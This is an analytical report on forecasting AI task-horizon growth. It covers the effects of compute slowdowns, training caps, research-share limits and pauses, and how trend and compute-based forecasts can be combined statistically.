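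Compute growth could slow sooner, though. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Renting chips takes almost no time, but building a large data centre takes two to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI expects this to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. Starting from $15 billion in 2025, spending would then grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold, or roughly half as fast on a log scale. Growth in the number of operations would slow by less, since a dollar buys more of them each year. Developers could also keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of total compute.

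Halving is therefore a reasonable case to work through. If compute growth had halved when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the doubling time would have risen from 131 to 262 days, and the date for a one-month horizon would have moved from June 2027 to October 2028. If growth halves in January 2027 instead, two-thirds of the necessary doublings will already have happened, and the date moves to December 2027.

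### How much the assumptions matter

The table applies other assumptions to the case in which growth halves in February 2026. The middle column gives the horizon's logarithmic growth rate after the slowdown as a share of the original rate.

| Assumption | Remaining growth | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 100% | June 2027 |
| Efficiency growth halves too | 50% | October 2028 |
| Research staff keep growing | 55% | July 2028 |
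| Efficiency growth halves only gradually | Falls towards 50% | May 2028 |
| Efficiency growth does not change | 74% | December 2027 |
| Compute explains only the older, slower trend | 68% | February 2028 |
| Slope γ is also a fifth lower | 40% | July 2029 |
| More compute per answer adds one doubling | 50% | February 2028 |

Whitfill and colleagues get the 55% in an appendix, where they add human researchers to the second equation. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

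The gradual version allows for the time efficiency takes to respond. Developers who already have a stock of good methods don't lose them when compute growth slows, and the next ideas are easier to find than they would be further along. If β is 1 and efficiency is growing 3.5-fold a year when compute growth halves, efficiency after t years is

A(t) = A(0) × (2 × e^(0.63t) − 1)

This eventually leaves efficiency twice as high as if its growth had halved immediately, so the date is about five months earlier. The value of β is only an example, but any gradual response shortens the delay.

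The table includes the older trend because the derivation requires horizons and compute to grow together at constant rates, and horizons have grown faster since 2024. METR concluded that faster compute growth did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If that is true more widely, halving compute growth may not halve the extra progress. The table assumes that halving compute growth slows only the part of progress that matches the old doubling time of 207 days.

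A lower slope has the opposite effect. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute increased, R² rose to 0.972, and the delay in reaching a one-week (40-hour) horizon rose from two years to seven. The original trend reached that horizon in about spring 2028, so the delays move it to roughly 2030 and 2035. Yet reports from November 2026 already describe models that finish week-long tasks. The projected slowdown hasn't happened, so these reports don't refute the link between compute and horizons, but a forecaster should update the paper's starting level and pace before using its delays.

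### If AI systems do the research

Leaving researchers out of the second equation rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more compute. The version with labour can show what that omission hides. With the estimates from the appendix, it becomes approximately

growth of Y = 0.454 × (1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of labour)

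If compute grows fourfold a year and labour 1.6-fold, the horizon grows 2.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth lowers this to 1.7-fold. But if AI systems increased the effective amount of research labour tenfold a year, the horizon would grow 2.9-fold a year even with compute growth halved. The formula probably overstates this effect, because it assumes labour can replace experiments without limit. If every new idea needs a large test run, more researchers would only add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

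Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a later period in which AI already does much of the research. It starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F runs from 0 to 1 over this period, and its speed is

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(research compute)

Research productivity, φ(F), rises tenfold over the period, which takes 18 months if compute doubles every six months. The same equation gives about 22 months if compute grows half as fast, and 32 months if it stops growing. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, by contrast, stopping compute growth eventually brings horizon growth close to zero.

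The two models differ on whether better AI can keep research going without more compute. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of this feedback loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. With compute and human labour fixed, progress accelerates only if the loop outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They calculate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the arrival of coding agents.

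On that estimate, a freeze in compute today would slow progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. But Cunningham and colleagues also find that the feedback has been getting stronger, and they call the calibration tentative. A forecast for 2027 can reasonably give most weight to the compute-limited model, but a forecast for 2030 needs both models. Gan either assumed the 18 months and most other inputs or took them from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the equation is more useful for comparing slowdowns than for putting dates on them.

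### How developers might respond to a cap

Developers with limited compute would have a stronger reason to look for efficient methods. Amodei, quoted in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, says that leading companies often find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. To make up for losing a fourfold yearly increase in compute, a developer would need two more 2x improvements a year, or about eight more 1.2x improvements.

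Discovering such improvements may not take much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations and calculates what fraction developers could have made under different compute caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But this method counts minor and major improvements equally, and it measures the compute used to develop an idea rather than the idea's value afterwards.

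An idea that takes little compute to find may still improve efficiency only in large training runs. The two scale-dependent changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified make up 88% of their extrapolated efficiency gains on a log scale. If future ideas are similar, a cap could slow the growth of A considerably even if it had little effect on the number of new ideas.

Developers could also use more compute to answer each question instead of training larger models. A cap on training wouldn't prevent this, and the compute series that Whitfill and colleagues use doesn't include compute spent on answering questions. If longer reasoning doubled the horizon once, it would save 262 days at the slowed pace and move the October 2028 date to February 2028. Developers might not be able to repeat that gain every year, because each repetition would probably make answers more expensive.

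### Steps for a conditional forecast

1. Write down which compute the measure limits and how much of it developers will have in each year. A limit on single training runs, on all research compute and on the number of chips are three different paths.
2. Choose at least two responses of algorithms, such as efficiency growth that continues unchanged and efficiency growth that slows with experimental compute. For later years, add a case in which AI does much of the research.
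3. State the lags. Developers may already have trained unreleased models when the measure starts, and after it ends they need time to train new ones.
4. Run the forecast with and without the measure from the same starting point, and give a range for both the date and the delay.

Slower growth widens the range of forecast dates because each doubling takes longer. With METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, the range for reaching a one-month time horizon is 16 months wide at the original pace. At half that pace, it is 32 months wide, from January 2027 to September 2029. The delay is less uncertain than the slower-pace date because both forecasts share the same starting error. It ranges from 6 to 22 months, with a central estimate of 16.

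### A limit on training runs

Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that, without such a limit, 10 notable models would exceed this level by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, so the law would soon affect many developers. Once a developer reaches the limit, C stops growing but E can keep growing. With λ/β at 0.95, the horizon still grows at 0.95/1.95, or 49%, of its original rate, and the doubling time rises from 131 days to about 268. If efficiency gains depend on larger runs, growth slows further.

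A government that wants to keep AI below a certain capability would have to lower its compute threshold over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes a factor of three, and would lower the minimum size of the chip clusters that inspectors have to monitor at the same rate. A threshold of 1,000 chips would then fall to about four after five years. At a factor of 60, it would fall below one chip in less than two years.

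The highest of these rates measure catching up, so they are relevant to setting a threshold, which has to keep everyone below a known level. Forecasting the frontier therefore requires a different value for the growth of A.

### A limit on the share used for research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, as one option, that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities. If the share was 50% before, as in Gan's scenario, research compute drops tenfold but then grows as fast as total compute.

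Such a limit changes the level of compute rather than its growth rate, so the delay doesn't keep increasing. If total compute quadruples every year, research limited to 5% of it regains its old amount of compute after 20 months. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would, which makes the drop fivefold and the recovery 14 months. With Gan's equation, the delay over the whole period of AI-driven research is 15 months for the tenfold drop and 10 for the fivefold one. The two models' estimates differ much less here than for a halving of growth.

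The AI Futures Project expects most of the extra time from fixed shares to come at relatively low capability levels. It would prefer more time later, when it thinks the risks are greater. It suggests instead that companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old, which would slow progress more at high capability levels. A forecast of only the final date would not show at which capability levels the extra time comes.

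### A pause of some months

Data centres may continue to grow during a pause in training. Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that if compute quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with one-eighth of its compute instead of one-half. If it still uses half, it partly catches up. By Gan's equation, a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period delays the end of that period by only about five months.

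The same effect appears in the running example. Suppose developers stop training and algorithm research for all of 2027. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon is about 69 hours when the pause begins. By the time they restart in January 2028, compute has grown on trend for another year. Under the split from Whitfill and colleagues, a new model trained with the old methods would have a horizon of about 186 hours, which is already past the one-month mark. If the agreement had also stopped the growth of compute, the first new model would start from about 69 hours.

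Stored-up compute also makes a long pause less stable. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a country whose AI is six months behind a leader that has stopped. The country would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later, so the leader would have less time to respond to secret development. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could cause very rapid progress once an agreement collapses. A forecast for a pause should therefore include a case in which the pause ends early, with the compute path continuing through the end date.

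The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an agreement between the United States and China that postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, and the length of a pause in a policy proposal is not a forecast of the delay it would cause. To turn the scenario into a conditional forecast, someone would have to specify how much compute each country adds during those years, what research continues, and how likely the agreement is to last.

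## Combining a compute-based forecast with a trend forecast

A forecaster who has both a compute chain and a trend line can average their forecasts. Averaging is most useful when the two forecasts have different errors, but a chain fitted to past task horizons shares many of the trend line's errors. Forecasters can also use the two methods for different years or different compute paths.

### The best weights for two forecasts

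Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on past errors. They found that the combination could have a lower mean square error than either set alone.

Let the trend's error have standard deviation σ₁ and the chain's σ₂, let ρ be the correlation between the errors, and suppose neither forecast has a steady bias. With weight w on the trend and 1 − w on the chain, the variance of the combined error is

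w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the trend:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose we are forecasting the base-10 logarithm of the task horizon two years from now. The trend forecast is 1,000 hours, with an error of 0.3 in the logarithm, or a factor of 2. The compute-chain forecast is 250 hours, with an error of 0.5, or a factor of about 3.2.

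| Correlation | Best weight on trend | Combined error | Combined forecast | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 690 hours | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.298 | 900 hours | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 1,000 hours | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 1.30 | 0.285 | 1,520 hours | 0.38 |

If the errors are independent, adding the chain to the trend improves the forecast, even though the chain is much less accurate. At a correlation of 0.5 it barely helps, and at 0.6 it gets no weight. In general, the less accurate forecast gets no weight when the correlation equals the smaller error divided by the larger, which here is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

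Above that point the chain's weight is negative, and the combined forecast lies outside the range of the two. This happens because the two forecasts then tend to miss in the same direction, with the chain missing by more, so a chain forecast below the trend suggests that the trend is too low as well. Few forecasters know the correlation well enough to rely on this. If the correlation is actually 0.5, the weights in the last row give an error of 0.34, which is worse than using the trend alone. It is safer to keep both weights between 0 and 1.

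### When the chain is fitted to the trend

Many compute chains start from a horizon measured by METR, and some use a rate of algorithmic progress chosen to fit past horizons. If METR's task lengths make recent horizons look twice as long as they are, the chain and the trend forecast will both start twice as high as they should. Both will also grow too fast if horizons grew unusually fast in the years used for fitting.

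In the extreme case, the chain's error is the trend's error plus some independent error of its own. The covariance of the two errors is then σ₁², so the correlation is

σ₁² / (σ₁σ₂) = σ₁/σ₂

The chain gets no weight at exactly this correlation, because a chain forecast that equals the trend forecast plus noise can't improve on the trend forecast.

A chain shares less of the trend's error if its coefficients come from elsewhere, such as experiments within one model family. Suppose the two forecasts share only the error in their starting level, which accounts for two-thirds of the variance of the trend's error. The correlation between their errors is then 0.4, the chain gets a weight of 0.14, and the combined error is 0.293. That is still a small gain for the work of building a chain. The chain becomes more valuable if compute departs from its past path, because the trend then has a large error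 that the chain can avoid.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have to estimate the errors and their correlation from past forecasts. If they estimate the weight from n independent past forecasts, the variance of the combined error rises by a factor of roughly 1 + 1/n. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, estimating the weight from 20 past forecasts raises the error from 0.298 to 0.31, so the trend alone does better. It takes about 75 past forecasts for the combination to beat the trend.

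If two methods are about equally accurate, a simple average avoids the error added by estimating weights. When the methods have errors of 0.30 and 0.35 with a correlation of 0.5, the best weights give a combined error of 0.277 and equal weights give 0.282. Weights estimated from 20 past forecasts give about 0.284.

Stock and Watson named the general pattern the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after finding that simple combinations repeatedly beat sophisticated ones. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the best schemes in their tests often adapted little or not at all to the data. It also describes Smith and Wallis's explanation, which is the same as in the example. When the best weights are close to equal, the error from estimating them can outweigh the benefit.

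Much evidence supports simple averages. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research. In the first M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 time series, the simple average beat the individual methods. In the more recent M4 competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. Genre and colleagues found few combination schemes that beat the simple average in forecasting economic growth and unemployment.

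*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work by Hendry and Clements showing that weights tuned to past accuracy may also do worse than equal weights when all the models are wrong and conditions change abruptly. This is a concern for AI forecasters because weights that would have worked before reasoning models appeared may not work afterward.

Others attribute the puzzle to how researchers estimate and test the combinations. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, show that the usual tests can have too little power to detect a better set of weights, which favours the simple average. More efficient estimation can avoid the problem where feasible. But the puzzle persists in practice, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes Bates and Granger's weights as performing poorly.

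The case for equal weights does not extend to a method that is clearly worse. In the first example, with errors of 0.3 and 0.5, equal weights beat the trend alone only if the correlation is below about 0.07. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple averages work best when the individual forecasts are both accurate and diverse. Since there are so few past forecasts of AI, it is reasonable to drop methods with a poor record or a doubtful basis and weight the rest equally.

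### Averages and mixtures

To combine whole probability distributions, forecasters can use a linear pool, which averages the probabilities that each method gives to every outcome. The variance of the pool is

w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₂² + w₁w₂ × (difference between the central forecasts)²

Pooling the forecasts of 1,000 and 250 hours with weights of 0.74 and 0.26 gives a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.26 for their weighted average if the errors are independent. The pooled distribution widens as the forecasts move further apart, but the error formula for the average doesn't include the distance between them.

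The average suits two noisy estimates of the same quantity whose errors are well known. The pool is better when one of the methods may simply be wrong and the forecaster doesn't know which, as is usually the case when the chain and the trend give very different forecasts. For the weights, *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) argues that a forecaster who can't tell which method is better can plausibly assume that all will do equally well.

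### The trend for early years and the chain for later ones

The weights on the two forecasts can vary with the forecast horizon. A trend line starts from recent results, so it is hard to beat over a few months, but any error in its slope causes a larger forecast error as the horizon lengthens. A compute-chain model may start from a less accurate level but still do better later if it includes a slowdown that extrapolation would miss.

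The assumptions behind the table are that the trend's error grows by 0.15 a year, the chain's error starts at 0.40 and grows by 0.05 a year, and the two errors are uncorrelated.

| Years ahead | Trend error | Chain error | Best weight on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

These growth rates are invented, and the record of AI forecasts is too short to measure the real ones, so the general pattern in the table is more credible than the specific numbers.

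Switching abruptly from one method to the other can make the forecast jump. In the two-year example, the forecast horizon would drop from 1,000 hours to 250 on the day of the switch. To avoid this, a forecaster can keep the level the trend has reached and use the compute chain only for growth after that date.

### The chain as a prior

A forecaster can also start from the chain's coefficients and adjust them to fit data. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2003), in *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs*, did this for the American economy. Their statistical model, a vector autoregression, predicted output growth, inflation and interest rates from the past four quarters of all three. They had to estimate 13 coefficients for each equation from 80 quarters of data.

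One way to steady the estimates is, in effect, to add artificial data from a small structural model to the real data. The ratio of artificial to real observations, λ, determines how much weight the structural model gets. The result is the plain statistical fit when λ = 0 and approaches the structural model as λ goes to infinity.

Forecasts improved as λ rose from zero. Their overall accuracy was about the same for values between 0.5 and 5 and fell sharply for much larger values. Long-range forecasts tended to need a larger λ than short-range ones, because they depend on powers of the estimated coefficients and so magnify noise. This supports relying more on structure at longer distances, as in the table above.

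Del Negro and Schorfheide also chose λ in advance, based on how well each version explained the data available at the time, since forecasters can't use a value found only after seeing the errors. The chosen λ was usually about 0.6, or 48 artificial quarters. Forecasts made this way were clearly more accurate than the plain fit. For output growth and inflation, they were also more accurate than forecasts using a common statistical prior, which pulls the coefficients towards a no-change forecast. The gain over that prior was around 1 to 1.5% at short horizons and larger beyond two years, but interest-rate forecasts were slightly worse at most horizons. Del Negro and Schorfheide warn that the results are specific to their models.

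The same idea works for the growth rate of task horizons. Suppose a chain with coefficients from controlled experiments predicts growth of 0.50 a year in log10 units (3.2-fold), with an error of 0.20. The trend gives 0.85 (sevenfold), with a standard error of 0.10. Weighting each by one over its variance gives

(25 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.85) / 125 = 0.78

or about sixfold growth a year. The chain counts for a quarter as much as the data, equivalent to a λ of 0.25. As new models come out and the trend's standard error falls, the chain's influence shrinks. If its coefficients came from the same trend, this calculation would use the data twice.

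A prior of this kind can also help with policy questions. Del Negro and Schorfheide corrected their structural model's forecasts for its past errors and assumed that the correction would still hold under a new monetary policy. They called the results promising in some dimensions. Similarly, if a chain underestimates today's horizons by a factor of 1.5, an AI forecaster can multiply the chain's forecasts under a compute cap by 1.5, though the correction may not hold under the cap.

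### Weights that follow recent accuracy

In a prediction pool, the weights depend on how much probability each method gave to what happened. If p₁ and p₂ are the probability densities that the trend and the chain gave to each past result, the forecaster chooses the w that maximises

Σ log(w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂)

A dynamic version counts recent results more heavily, so the weights on the two forecasts can change as conditions do. This is useful when one method does better in stable periods and the other does better when, say, compute becomes scarce.

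Weights estimated from only a few results are very unstable. Suppose the trend and chain have the same errors and gap between forecasts as in the first example. If the first measured horizon matches the trend's forecast, the best weight on the trend is 1, and if the next matches the chain's, that weight drops to 0.44. A single horizon measurement can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so much of that movement would be noise. A forecaster can reduce this movement by averaging the new weight with the old one, but Stock and Watson's results suggest that weights that adapt very little are often better.

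### Weights for different compute paths

If the main uncertainty is whether compute growth will slow, it makes more sense to assign probabilities to compute paths than to methods. The forecaster can use the trend forecast, or a combination of the two forecasts, for the path on which compute keeps growing as before, and the compute-based forecast for the path on which it slows.

The overall forecast is then the average of the forecasts for each path, weighted by the paths' probabilities. Anyone who disagrees about the chance of a slowdown can change that probability and keep the rest, which isn't possible if the forecaster has included that judgement in the weight given to the compute-chain model.

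### How AI forecasters combine methods

The AI Futures Project has published one of the more explicit combinations. It forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading developer would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers. The group's timelines model requires an estimate of the effective compute needed to reach that level, which it at first based only on task horizons. In the discussion of the group's *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster said that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up coding would be significantly better than METR's task-horizon trend.

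In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two more anchors in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026): the speed-up of software engineers at AI companies and the revenue of the leading developer. They wanted alternatives to the horizon because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would have, and because forecasters disagree about how much faster than exponential the growth in horizons will be as effective compute rises.

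The coding anchor has a simple version that needs no compute. It assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder, which gives

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

or May 2028. The starting value is very uncertain. METR's study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

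Revenue had already influenced AI Futures Project's overall judgement. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolated revenue over time, from about $20 billion to $100 trillion around the end of 2031, with growth of 4.1-fold a year. The August version instead fits revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, with revenue rising tenfold for every 15 points. A compute slowdown in the model therefore affects revenue, though the model still omits other influences, such as how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

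Each forecaster assigned weights to the three anchors, and the model mixed their distributions accordingly. According to the AI Futures Project, coding speed-up got the most weight because it is clearer what value corresponds to an Automated Coder and because its trend is closer to exponential. The forecasters then adjusted the mixture by judgement. Halstead lowered the model's 70% probability by January 2030 to 60%, partly to account for unknown factors. Lifland moved his forecast to a later date for similar reasons. He had done the same with an earlier model, and in retrospect found his own date more plausible than the model's.

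Kokotajlo's final central date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their probabilities for one by January 2030 were just under 90%, 60% and 50% respectively, and averaging the three with equal weight gives about two-thirds. All these figures assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A 20% chance of a slowdown that rules out an Automated Coder by November 2027 would lower Kokotajlo's probability for that date from 50% to 40%.

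The three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But the anchors are not fully independent, because all three use the same projection of effective compute. If that projection is too fast, every date is too early. The same person also chose the parameters for each anchor. The group tried not to look at results while choosing them, but acknowledges that it may have been biased towards its existing views. Lifland had seen the output of the simple coding model before he set his parameters for that anchor.

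### The lack of tests

No published backtest seems to compare a combined forecast of AI capabilities with its component forecasts. The results of Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the gain from combining might be small. When they predicted benchmark scores through PC-1, the error was 0.082 using release dates and 0.105 using compute. Assuming both errors were measured on the same models, adding the compute-based forecast to the date-based one would help only if the correlation between their errors was below 0.78. Both forecasts use PC-1 and the same curve from PC-1 to benchmark scores, so the correlation could well be that high.

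The closest thing to a test came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. That counts against the August model, but it is one result, and the measurement is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

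The forecasters responded by listing several methods side by side. Their new target was a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would let a company replace all its human researchers. Simple extrapolations put it between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters also kept only the simulated futures from the August model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median moved later. Filtering lets new data override a prior, but it gives too much weight to a noisy estimate if it treats the estimate as exact.

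Panels of forecasters may eventually provide better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) collected forecasts of METR's task horizon from experts and from superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). Later measurements can test how accurate the panels' average forecasts were, but not whether adding a compute chain to a trend forecast makes it more accurate.

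### Signs that a combination is going wrong

Double counting is easy to miss because forecasts can look different and still use the same data. Naam points out that other well-known charts of a coming AI takeoff often rely on METR's horizons. The November report also affected people's judgement, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls it the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm among people who worry about AI takeover. If METR's estimate is too high, many of these people's forecasts will be wrong together. A forecaster can check for double counting by listing the data behind each forecast, then removing one source at a time to see how much the combined forecast changes.

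Double counting also makes intervals too narrow. Suppose five forecasts each have an error of 0.3, and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8. Their average has an error of 0.27, so the five are worth about as much as 1.2 independent forecasts. Someone who treats them as independent will calculate an error of 0.13, and the resulting 90% interval will contain the true value only about 58% of the time. A combined interval much narrower than the best single method's therefore needs a good justification beyond agreement between the methods.

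An average can also mix answers to different questions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) points out that people discussing timelines are often timing different milestones. This applies to the AI Futures Project's own updates, where the August dates are for an Automated Coder and the November dates are for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Averaging them would give a date for neither. The same problem arises with horizons at 50% and 80% success, and with forecasts that make different assumptions about compute. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, a one-month horizon arrives in June 2027 if compute growth continues and in October 2028 if it halved in February 2026. The average, February 2028, is eight months off in either case.
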